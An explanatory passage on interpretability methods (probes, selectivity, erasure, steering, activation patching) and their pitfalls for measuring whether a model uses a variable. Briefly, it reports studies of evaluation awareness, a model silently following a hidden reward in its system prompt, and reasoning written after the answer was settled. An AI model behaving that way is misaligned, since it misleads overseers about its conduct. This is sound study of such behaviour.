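The two larger probes are about equally accurate, but the MLP can memorise almost any labelling of words. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. In the language model studied, the first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

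Control tasks have a weakness. To memorise a word's tag, the probe must identify the word from its activation, so high control accuracy partly reflects the activations and not just the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports an example. Its own method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is a reason to try a simpler probe, but it doesn't prove that the activations lack the information being probed for.

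Most hidden variables describe a whole situation rather than a word, so the analyst has to base the random labels on whatever shortcut the probe could use. In the login experiment, random labels that depended only on a transcript's phrasing showed that the early layers' high scores came partly from memorised templates. The author therefore used layer 18, although layer 4 had the highest accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's reasoning would lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To test this, the researchers shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat the shuffled ones by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC, depending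 on the model, so they were detecting more than position.

### When the probe finds nothing

A network may carry a variable even when a probe for it scores near chance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) treats probe accuracy as a lower bound on the information available to a linear method, because a better probe or position might recover more.

The choice of layer can matter a good deal. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, tested probes for gender, race, religion and age. They found that the last layer was never the best, and that the best layer beat it by 0.9 to 6.0 AUROC points. The best layer was often the first or second, which makes sense for variables that a single word reveals. A variable that takes several steps to compute would probably appear later.

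A probe's accuracy also depends on which token position it reads. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that a typo changes the activation sharply at the affected token, which can make a probe that reads only that position fail. The disturbance fades within a few tokens, so the probe works again if it reads slightly later. Another option is an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each position. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares this type with others.

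Weak signals are hard to detect with a small test set. If a probe's scores are unrelated to the labels, AUROC on 50 test examples of each class has a standard error of 0.058. Cross-validation makes the standard error larger, and Hai and Li multiply it by 1.4 to be safe, which gives 0.081. A one-sided test at the 5% level then misses a true AUROC of 0.70 about one time in five. With 200 examples of each class, the same test misses a true AUROC of 0.60 equally often.

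More data won't help if most of the texts don't involve the variable. Hai and Li's probes scored 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute when every sentence mentioned the attribute. The probes scored only 0.67 to 0.73 on a set in which 30% of the sentences mentioned it and the rest had random labels. In 49% of pairs drawn from that set, neither sentence contains any information about its label, so the probe does no better than chance on those pairs, and the highest possible AUROC is 0.51 + 0.49/2, or 0.755. Including messages unrelated to refunds would have the same effect for the refund agent.

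Sometimes the information seems to be absent. In the login experiment, the probe could not distinguish two failures from a locked account at positions where the event counts did not determine the state. Its accuracy was 50.8%, and no layer did meaningfully better. To test whether the model held a wrong count or none at all, the author trained two new probes on separate halves of the data and compared their answers where the original probe had been wrong. They agreed in only 34% of these cases, whereas a definite wrong count should usually have led both to the same answer. This check is useful, but probes trained on half the data are noisier and would disagree more anyway. Agreement wouldn't prove that the model held a wrong count either, since both probes might rely on the same surface cue.

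The author also found that the probe identified "two failures" correctly 82% of the time right after a failed attempt, but only 10% of the time after five to eight uneventful turns, when it usually answered "locked". The post describes this as the model becoming more certain that the account is locked, but the probe could produce the same pattern without any such change in the model. If the model's internal state contains no count of failures, and long uneventful stretches after a failed attempt are more common in locked sessions, the probe will learn to answer "locked" during those stretches.

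### "Black or white" and "mine or yours"

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs and turn over each other's discs. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. After training on random legal games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The researchers then used probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, while a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer was wrong on as few as 1.7%. The nonlinear probe was wrong on more than 25% when used on an untrained network, so it wasn't working out the board by itself. This suggested that the trained network encodes the board nonlinearly.

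Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels instead of the probe. They asked whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was:

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

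Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A disc is black when m × t is +1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe can only add weighted numbers, so it can't multiply m by t. The direction that indicates black on one turn indicates white on the next, so averaged over a whole game, it indicates neither colour. The probe can still find the empty squares, which make up about half the board on average. Guessing the colour of the discs on the other squares would give about 75% accuracy overall, which matches the linear probe's result.

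Interventions by both groups showed that the network's moves depend on a record of the board, but someone who had tried only linear probes for "black or white" could have concluded that it had no clear record. A nonlinear probe can catch this mistake. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a linear probe read a variable poorly in some small networks and a nonlinear probe recovered nothing extra, which makes the negative result more credible. Training separate linear probes for different contexts can also catch the mistake. On black's turns alone, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so a linear probe for "black or white" would have worked.

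### How probe errors dilute a difference

Suppose a probe is right with probability a, whether the hidden variable is 0 or 1, and the two values are equally common. Let p₁ be the payment rate when the variable is 1 and p₀ the rate when it is 0. If the probe's errors are unrelated to the decision, a share a of the runs it marks "yes" really have the value 1, and the rest have the value 0. The payment rates in the two groups are:

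marked "yes": a·p₁ + (1 − a)·p₀

marked "no": (1 − a)·p₁ + a·p₀

Subtracting the second from the first gives (2a − 1)(p₁ − p₀). With 80% accuracy, 60% of the true difference remains, and with chance accuracy (50%), none of it does.

If the agent pays in 88% of runs with a positive finding and 27% of runs with a negative one, the true difference is 61 points. If a probe that is 80% accurate sorts the runs, the two groups have payment rates of 75.8% and 39.2%, a difference of 36.6 points. Smaller differences take more runs to detect. If the true rates are 88% and 73%, the observed difference falls from 15 points to 9, and an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 300 runs per group instead of 105. Even with a perfect probe, the difference would only be a correlation, because the analyst sorted the runs by the variable instead of setting it.

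The dilution is worse when one value is rare. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, gives the fraction of the true difference that remains as 1 minus the error rate in the "yes" group minus the error rate in the "no" group. Suppose 5% of runs have the value 1 and the probe is 90% accurate for both values. Of 1,000 runs, it marks 45 "yes" correctly and 95 "yes" incorrectly, so 68% of the "yes" group is wrong. In the "no" group, 5 of 860 are wrong. Only about 32% of the true difference remains, compared with 80% if the two values were equally common.

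These factors describe the average over many samples. A single estimate can still be higher than the true value by chance, as *Exposure misclassification bias in the estimation of vaccine effectiveness* points out for vaccine studies.

### When the errors are related to the decision

If the probe's errors depend on the decision, the observed difference can be too small, too large or in the wrong direction. Suppose the agent pays half the time whatever the variable's value, and the probe partly detects whether the agent is about to pay. When the value is 1, the probe outputs "yes" in 90% of the runs that end in payment and 70% of those that end in refusal. When the value is 0, it outputs "yes" in 30% and 10%. The probe is still 80% accurate, but its errors alone create a 20-point difference in payment rate between the "yes" group (60%) and the "no" group (40%).

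A probe can hide a real dependence if it answers "yes" less often when the agent is about to pay. Suppose the agent pays in two thirds of runs when the value is 1 and one third when it is 0. When the value is 1, the probe answers "yes" in 70% of the runs where the agent pays and 90% of the runs where it doesn't. When the value is 0, those figures are 10% and 30%. The agent then pays in exactly 50% of runs whether the probe answers "yes" or "no", so the 33-point difference disappears. Reading the activation well before the decision reduces the risk that the probe picks up the decision itself, but not the risk that a feature of the text affects both the probe's answer and the decision.

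Researchers who use automatic labels have run into the same problem. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) examined a 92% accurate toxicity classifier that too often flagged comments disclosing the writer's race or ethnicity. Likes appeared to have a small negative relationship with toxicity when they used the classifier's labels, but they detected no relationship when they used human labels. They also warn that even random errors can make an estimate too large when an analysis includes several variables.

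Farahat used a language model to find remote jobs among 35,618 postings and measured how much more they paid. The model missed 55% of the remote jobs. Among comparable postings, the ones it missed paid about 8% more than the ones it found. The estimated pay gap was about 9% before correction and 15% after. Checking only the postings labelled remote would have shown very few mistakes, because the errors that distorted the estimate were remote jobs labelled as not remote.

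Both papers correct the estimates with a sample of cases whose true values are known. An analyst with a probe can do this for the label, for example by checking purchase dates in both the "yes" and "no" groups. The correction recovers the relationship between the decision and the purchase date. It recovers the relationship between the decision and the agent's own finding only to the extent that the agent got the date right.

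## Testing whether the model uses what a probe reads

Networks often carry information that their task doesn't require. In 2021, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that probes could read grammatical properties the task didn't require, such as verb tense. With synthetic data, probes read such properties well above chance even when the properties varied at random. An accurate probe for the refund agent's finding might likewise be reading information that the agent computes but doesn't use.

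To test whether a model uses the information a probe reads, an analyst changes that information inside the network and measures the model's output. The analyst can erase the direction the probe reads, push the activation along it (steering), or swap the activation's value along it between two runs. In the formulas below, h is an activation, v is a direction of length 1, and v·h is the reading along that direction.

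### Which direction to change

Even a perfect probe's weights can give the wrong direction for changing an activation. Suppose two numbers in an activation are z + n and n, where z is the variable (+1 or −1) and n is unrelated variation that averages zero. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, so its weights point along (1, −1). If a later layer adds the two numbers, it gets z + 2n, which depends on z. But steering along (1, −1) raises one number and lowers the other by the same amount, so the sum stays the same and the model seems not to use z.

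The difference between the two groups' average activations points along (1, 0), and moving an activation along it does change the sum. Both steering studies described below use this difference in means.

### Erasing the direction

The simplest form of erasure gives every run the same reading, the average m over many prompts:

h′ = h − (v·h − m)v

Erasing only the direction a probe reads can miss a real dependence if the activation contains a second copy of the variable. Suppose an activation contains both z and 2z. A probe that reads only the first number is perfectly accurate, but erasing that number leaves the second. Amnesic probing therefore trains a new probe on what remains, erases its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) achieves this in one step and changes the activations as little as possible. It works because logistic regression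 can't use the activations to predict a variable once their average is the same for both values of the variable.

Neither method removes a variable that the network stores nonlinearly, as Othello-GPT does with whether a disc is black or white. Later layers may also recover an erased variable from other positions in the text.

Erasure can give a false positive when the direction also carries other information. If customers with old purchases tend to write angrier messages, erasing the direction may also remove the agent's record of their tone, and the decision may have depended on the tone.

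The usual control erases the same number of random directions, but it is too weak. In an activation of 4,000 numbers, a random direction holds on average 1/4,000 of the variance, so erasing it hardly changes the activation. A fairer control makes a random change to each activation of the same size as the change made by the erasure being tested.

### Steering along the direction

Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

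h′ = h + αv

The control adds a random vector of the same length, often at right angles to v.

Steering can give a false negative if α is too small or if it is applied at a layer where the model has already used the variable. If "pay" leads by 2 logits, steering that reduces that lead by 1 logit doesn't change the decision at temperature zero, although the effect would be measurable in the logits.

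A large α causes false positives. If the reading normally lies between −1 and 1, an α of 10 puts the network in a state that never occurs, and the decision may change through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Steering in a late layer can also directly raise the probability of the word "pay" without changing the finding about the return period. And if the disturbance makes the model answer at random, half of its yes/no answers will flip.

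### Swapping the value between runs

Swapping is activation patching along a single direction. To give run B the reading from run A, the analyst computes:

h_B′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

A swap replaces the probe's reading with one the model produced in another run, so there is no α to choose. One control makes a change of the same size along a random direction. Another, a placebo, swaps in the reading from a run where the variable has the same value. A swap gives a false negative if the two runs don't differ in the variable, or if the model represents the variable along several directions and the swap changes only one.

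The analyst can take v from a probe or search for it. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses gradient descent to find directions along which swaps change the model's output as a hypothesis predicts. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps that give the predicted output.

MIB, a 2025 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, has a track for locating known causal variables by this kind of test. DAS scored best. Features from sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels to break activations into many rarely active parts, did no better than the individual numbers in the activation.

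A search over thousands of dimensions can find a direction that works only on the prompt pairs it used, so the analyst should test the direction on other pairs. A successful swap can be misleading even on those pairs.

### A swap that works through a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates the problem with a tiny network. The network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The first number is disconnected, meaning that it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0, but changing it would change the output. Only the third carries x to the output.

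Suppose the analyst runs the network with x = 1 and swaps in the reading from a run with x = 5, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two readings are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the hidden numbers, which become (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if x had been 5. But the swap didn't change the third number, the only one the network normally uses. The readings differed because the disconnected number differed between the runs, and swapping them also changed the dormant number, which raised the output.

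This could produce a false positive for the refund agent. Suppose the agent records the customer's language but doesn't use it in the decision. A search could combine that record with a dormant direction that affects payment. Swapping the value along the combined direction between an English and a French customer would then change the decision.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the two names, first inside the MLP of layer 8 and then in the residual stream after that layer. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. A successful swap should make the model prefer the wrong name:

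| Swapped part | Fall in logit difference | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A fall of 100% would leave the two names tied on average. The MLP has 3,072 internal activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect its output. Removing the disconnected part of the DAS direction eliminated most of the direction's effect, even though swapping that part alone did nothing. In a similar test in the residual stream, most of the effect remained, with a fall of 127.5%.

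Swapping the whole component is a check for this problem that takes little compute. If swapping the whole component has no effect but swapping a single direction inside it has a large one, the direction is suspect. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the component might instead hold two records of the variable whose effects normally cancel, but they consider it implausible that nearly every MLP layer along such a route would contain such a pair.

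### The published reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part. Their example is the tiny network's third hidden number, which clearly carries x. They split its direction, (0, 0, 1), into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the remainder alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, a fifth of the full effect, so a direction that both sides consider genuine would fail the test.

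That calculation is mistaken, because the swap formula requires a direction of length 1 and the remainder is shorter. Rescaling the remainder to length 1 gives an output of 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their argument, but the argument fails once the remainder is rescaled. The corrected result doesn't support the other side either, because only one direction affects this network's output, and so the remainder of almost any direction passes the test, including that of the misleading (1, 1, 0)/√2. This tiny network therefore can't show whether the test is sound. GPT-2's MLP, with 768 dimensions that matter, is more informative.

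The wider argument holds despite this error. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the tiny network's hidden layer would make the misleading direction the faithful one, so the labels "misleading" and "faithful" depend partly on the choice of axes. But they argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of other components.

The two groups also disagree about the GPT-2 result. Wu and colleagues consider 4.2% accuracy a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these prompts right and their own work on another model reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues argue that a shift of nearly half the logit difference matters, because several components usually contribute to the answer and three such shifts would change it.

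The whole-layer swap is more useful for measuring dependence than the definition of an illusion. Replacing all of the MLP's activations with those from the other prompt slightly strengthened the right answer, so the decision showed no dependence on this layer's record of the name order, even if patching a single direction inside the layer could change the answer.

### Answers that a probe can read before the reasoning

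A model may settle on an answer before it writes its reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this with five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on four sets of yes/no questions. For each set, they used 500 questions to compute the difference in means at the last token before the reasoning, and another 500 to test whether it predicted the final answer. AUROC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 model-task pairs. It was lowest for logic puzzles (0.69 to 0.88), where reasoning generally improved accuracy most.

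They also removed the reasoning, putting an ellipsis in its place, or replaced it with a version that implied the opposite answer. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, with 50 correctly answered questions per task:

| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Answers changed by removal | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Logic puzzles | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |
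| Social acceptability | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Plausible sports claims | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |

On the sports questions, a probe could predict the answer very well in advance, yet half the answers changed when the model answered without its reasoning. On the anachronism questions, the model didn't need its reasoning, but it usually followed a misleading version of it. So an answer that a probe can read early can still change.

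Cox and colleagues then steered along the difference in means while the model wrote its reasoning and answer. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length, at right angles to the steering direction. Steering towards the opposite answer flipped more answers than the control for every model and task. The control's flip rate levelled off near 50%, as we would expect if the model were guessing, so the number of flips is hard to interpret without this comparison. The gap was clearest in the two largest models, where random vectors flipped fewer answers.

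Steering also changed the reasoning. Some models invented false premises, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player, and others gave correct premises followed by a conclusion that contradicted them. Cox and colleagues take the contradictions as evidence that the direction affects the answer without going through the written reasoning. But they steered at every token, including the answer, so the steering may just have favoured one answer at the end. They acknowledge this and suggest a future test in which steering stops before the final answer.

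In GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length, the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.9 on the anachronisms, but steering flipped barely more answers than the control. Cox and colleagues suggest that this model relies more on its written reasoning. The steering result could also be a false negative, since they used only one method and one direction.

### Tool choices before the reasoning

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a model's decision to call a tool, using two reasoning models and two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. A probe predicted the decision before the first word of reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.90 for all four pairs of model and benchmark and above 0.95 for three of them. The probe's accuracy dropped early in the reasoning and was nearly perfect by the end.

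They steered 100 held-out examples in each direction, away from calling a tool or towards it. At the strongest setting, these shares of decisions flipped:

| Model and benchmark | Steered away from tool | Steered towards tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, they steered with a true/false direction from an unrelated task, at a similar strength, and no decisions flipped. This is a better control than a random vector because the direction corresponds to something the model represents. The result also suggests that few of the flips in the main experiment came from sampling a new response.

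In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play a song when its only tool was for setting the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music, but under steering, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

For GLM on BFCL, the researchers used an α of 30 instead of 12 because the activations were much larger. The rows therefore aren't on a common scale, so the low figures for GLM on When2Call don't show that its choices depend less on the direction. Esakkiraja and colleagues, like Cox and colleagues, also kept steering while the model wrote. Swapping the reading only at the last token before the reasoning would test more directly whether the early state matters.

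### When the probe and the patch disagree

A probe's direction and best layer may be poor guides to where a behaviour originates. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra and colleagues compared their probe with an intervention on Qwen2.5-7B. The probe predicted which physics problems were sensitive to an irrelevant detail, and worked best at layer 18. For the intervention, they took 20 highly sensitive families of problems and knocked out four attention heads at layer 16. They measured how much of the drop in confidence this removed, where 1 means all of it:

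| Intervention | Share of the drop removed |
|---|---|
| Knocking out the four heads | 1.870 |
| Activations from a stable family with a similar detail | 0.590 |
| Activations from a family with the same answer | 0.405 |
| The same knockout at another layer | 0.374 |
| Random changes of the same size | 0.021 |
| Activations from an unrelated family | −0.037 |

A figure above 1 means the drop turned into a rise. When the researchers capped each family at 1, the average was 0.969. One head accounted for nearly all the effect, with a score of 1.848 on its own.

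Some of the knockout's effect probably has nothing to do with sensitivity, because activations from a stable family removed about a third as much of the drop as the single head did. A comparison with random changes, against which the knockout looks about 90 times as strong, can't reveal this because a random change is unlikely to affect anything the heads normally carry.

Adding the probe's direction to 30 stable families, at twice the probe's own scale, pushed only 37% of them over the threshold for sensitivity, which is a drop of 0.5 nats (units of natural-log probability). Copying activations from sensitive families into stable ones had a much larger effect, increasing the drop by an average of 3.56 nats. The activations evidently contain more of what produces the behaviour than the probe's single direction does.

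The probe also needed different directions for different types of irrelevant detail. Its directions for an unrelated quantity and for a distractor in the same units as the answer were almost at right angles, and a probe trained on either type did no better than chance on the other. The heads had an effect on both types. The researchers chose them using same-unit distractors, but knocking them out also removed more than half of the drop in all five families tested with unrelated quantities. Knocking them out removed little of the drop in four of the five families that restated a quantity in different units.

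The method didn't transfer to other models. In a DeepSeek model, knocking out heads at the probe's best layer removed only 0.086 of the drop. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 1.748, but the 95% interval ran from −3.461 to 6.653. That interval is compatible with a large effect in either direction, so the result shouldn't count as a finding of no effect.

### Measuring the probe's score instead of the model's output

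Showing that a model uses a variable requires measuring how an intervention on that variable changes the model's output. Suppose a linear probe gives a weight of 2 to an activation of 1.5. Setting that activation to zero lowers the probe's score by 3, whether or not any later layer uses it.

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained probes to recognise relations between words, such as opposites. They removed or inserted the sparse-autoencoder features with the largest probe weights, then measured how far the probe favoured one relation over the others. They found, for example, that the relation from "dog" to the more general "animal" was harder to suppress than the relation from "dog" to "beagle". This result concerns the probe and the features it reads. Diera and Scherp state that they make no causal claim about the model's predictions, but readers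 could easily infer one from their use of words such as "necessity" and "sufficiency".

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how the same interventions affected both a probe and the model. Their probe estimates P(IK), the "probability that I know", from the model's last layer. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained the probe to predict the share that were correct. They then blanked out the words naming the subject of a question, restored activations at one place at a time, and recorded both the probe's output and the model's probability of the right answer.

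If the probe's output and the model's probability depend on the same parts of the network, restoring the activations at a place that closes half the gap for one should close half the gap for the other. Across eight models and a sample of 100 factual questions, this rule explained more than 60% of the variance in the model's probability in most cases. When the researchers instead removed whole attention or MLP layers, the rule explained a median of 33% of the variance, though it still did better than chance in 36 of 38 tests.

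However, the probe was an unreliable substitute for the model. Interventions usually changed the probe's output more than the model's, and sometimes changed the two in opposite directions. For a question about who owns Google Street View, restoring the word "Google" increased the probe's confidence but lowered the model's probability of answering "Google" to below what it was with the subject blanked out.

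Even close agreement wouldn't show that the model uses its confidence. The same earlier layers could supply both the answer and the information the probe reads, without either influencing the other. An analyst could test for use by steering the model along the confidence direction and checking whether it declines to answer more often.

### Unspoken evaluation awareness

No one can directly label whether a model thinks it is being tested, so even checking a probe's reading is difficult. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so researchers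 don't have to choose which variable to look for in advance, as they would with a probe.

The descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that aren't in the text. The researchers therefore tested whether signs of evaluation awareness rose and fell as expected. They sampled 50 tokens from each response by Claude Opus 4.6 and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions suggested that the model thought it was in a test. They made three checks:

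- **Tests against real use.** Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which the model never mentioned being tested.
- **Steering.** Pushing the model towards a direction for "this is a test" raised the rate on all six evaluations, and pushing away from it lowered the rate.
- **More realistic prompts.** On 11 evaluations, rewriting the prompts to look more like real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged, though some of the differences were within the noise.

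Together, these checks are good evidence that the descriptions track something like evaluation awareness, but the percentages don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being evaluated. One token in 50 is enough for a response to count as aware, so the rate is very sensitive to errors. If 1% of descriptions were false alarms, independently of one another, 39% of responses would count as aware. The method can also miss awareness. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method flagged fewer responses than the model's own words did, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage.

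None of the three checks shows that awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour. To show that, the analyst would have to steer this awareness and measure the resulting behaviour, for instance the rate of blackmail.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured behaviour in a simpler case. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of an activation at the end of the formula. They then rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and used the difference between them to steer the model at that one token. The model gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered with a random vector, and it still always answered with a number. Since the edit didn't mention odd numbers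 as the desired answer, this is fairly direct evidence that the choice depended on the model's internal representation of the reward.

A failed edit would be harder to interpret. When the researchers changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", steering worked only about half the time. They suggest the plan may matter more at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or be lost in the conversion to text and back.

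## One decision measured by all three methods, and how to report a zero

Replay, patching and a probe can give different numbers for the same hidden variable. We can see why with a made-up decision, because we write its rules and so know the right answer.

Suppose the refund agent starts by searching the customer's history in one of two ways, each with a 50% chance. Only one of the searches finds an old fraud warning. If the agent finds the warning, it classes the account as suspicious and the hidden variable H is 1. Otherwise H is 0. Three units in the network, A, B and C, each hold a copy of H. The agent refuses the refund with probability 0.9 if A or B is 1, and with probability 0.1 if both are 0. Nothing later in the network reads C. In the factual run, H was 1 and the agent refused.

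Changing H from 1 to 0 lowers the chance of refusal from 0.9 to 0.1, so the true effect is −0.8. The measurements give these results:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Probe on A, B or C | Reads H perfectly from each |
| Noising A alone, or B alone | 0 |
| Noising A and B together | −0.8 |
| Denoising A alone, or B alone | +0.8 |
| Noising or denoising C | 0 |
| Replay from just after the search | 0 |
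| Replay from the search | −0.4 |
| Replay from the search, counting only redraws that changed H | −0.8 |

Noising A has no effect because B still holds a 1. Noising units one at a time therefore can't distinguish A from C, but denoising can, because A can trigger a refusal and C can't. The interaction term from Vaidvanathan and colleagues also shows the redundancy between A and B, at 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8. Their separate measure for a pair of components has the opposite sign, +0.8, because noising both units lowers the chance of refusal by 0.8 more than the sum of their separate effects.

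Replay from just after the search gives zero because the search result is already in the text, so H is 1 in every continuation. Replay from the search itself gives −0.4, half the true effect, because half of the redraws repeat the original search. Dividing −0.4 by the change rate of 0.5 gives the full effect, −0.8. Both replay estimates are differences from placebo continuations, in which the agent refuses 90% of the time. If they were instead differences from the recorded refusal, counted as 1, they would be −0.1 and −0.5.

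The probe can also produce the right number here. If the analyst sorts many runs into two groups by the probe's reading, the agent refuses in 90% of one group and 10% of the other. That gap equals the causal effect only because the agent chose its search at random. If the agent searched more thoroughly when the item was expensive, the two groups would also differ in price. The gap is the same whether the probe reads A, B or C, so the analyst can't use it to tell which unit matters.

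### When neither unit holds the variable alone

Now suppose the network stores H as the exclusive-or of two other units, P and Q, so H is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. All four combinations of P and Q are equally likely, and the agent refuses with probability 0.9 when H is 1 and 0.1 when H is 0.

A logistic probe that receives only P and Q predicts H no better than chance. H is 1 half the time whatever the value of P, and likewise for Q. When both weights are zero, the slope of the probe's training error with respect to P's weight is the average of (0.5 − H) × P, which is zero. Since the training error has only one minimum, the best fit has zero weights and gives every run a 50% chance of H = 1. A probe that also receives the product P × Q predicts H perfectly, because H = P + Q − 2PQ.

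Patching P alone is misleading in a different way. Suppose the factual run has P = 1 and Q = 0. In a run with H = 0, P and Q are either both 0 or both 1. Patching P from a run where both are 0 lowers the chance of refusal by 0.8, and patching it from a run where both are 1 changes nothing, so the average effect is −0.4. The placebo, which patches P from runs with H = 1, has the same average effect. Some of those runs have the same values as the factual run, so patching P changes nothing. The others have P = 0 and Q = 1, so patching P makes both values 0 and again lowers the chance of refusal by 0.8. Subtracting the placebo therefore gives an effect of zero, even though P helps to determine every decision.

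Patching P and Q together gives −0.8 from runs with H = 0 and exactly 0 from runs with H = 1. Replay from the search still gives −0.4, because its result doesn't depend on how the network stores H.

### What a zero from each method means

| | Replay | Activation patching | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies | One step, and everything the agent does after it | One or more activations, and everything the network computes from them | Nothing within a run; the analyst compares different runs |
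| Holds fixed | The text and the environment before the step | The text before the decision, the weights and all activations that don't depend on the patch | The model and its behaviour |
| Requires | A run the analyst can restore and continue | Access to activations, and a second prompt on which the variable differs | Access to activations, and examples with known values |
| Costs | Often hundreds of full continuations per step | One run per patch and pair of prompts, if the decision is a single token | One run per labelled example, then very little per reading |
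| A zero means | Redrawing or changing this step doesn't change the decision, given the text before it | Changing this activation alone doesn't change the decision, given the other activations | This type of probe can't read the variable at this place |

The choice of method can depend on how much compute is available. Detecting a 10-point change from sampled decisions takes about 400 continuations, each of which may be thousands of tokens long. Patching needs the most compute when the analyst searches a large model neuron by neuron.

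### An order of work

For an analyst with access to the model's activations, this order avoids most wasted effort:

1. Define the decision and the smallest effect that would matter, such as a 10-point change in the refusal rate. Replay the run unchanged to measure the noise floor, and use it to work out how many runs are necessary.
2. Change the variable in the text, either by editing the prompt or by replaying from the step that sets it. If you don't know which step that is, replay from earlier and earlier steps and record the change rate for each.
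3. Train a probe on runs with both values of the variable. Use it to check that the prompts for patching differ in the variable, and to find where the network carries it.
4. Patch the whole residual stream at those places, then groups of components, then single components. Patch in both directions and include a placebo.
5. For every result of zero, run a positive control, which is a test on an effect that is known to exist.

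The first step can save the most compute. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) recommends calculating the smallest detectable effect from measured variation before starting a large experiment. If detecting the effect would take too many runs, the analyst should change the measurement, for example by using the logit difference in place of sampled decisions. Mahale goes further by fixing the rule for choosing the sample size in advance, so nobody can adjust the number after seeing the results.

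The second step comes before the probe because it tests the whole variable at once. In the refund example, it detects the effect no matter how the network stores H. If it detects no effect, the variable may still act through two routes that cancel out, as with the closed door and the key in the DeepMind experiment. Splitting the runs by situation, or holding later steps fixed, can reveal the cancellation.

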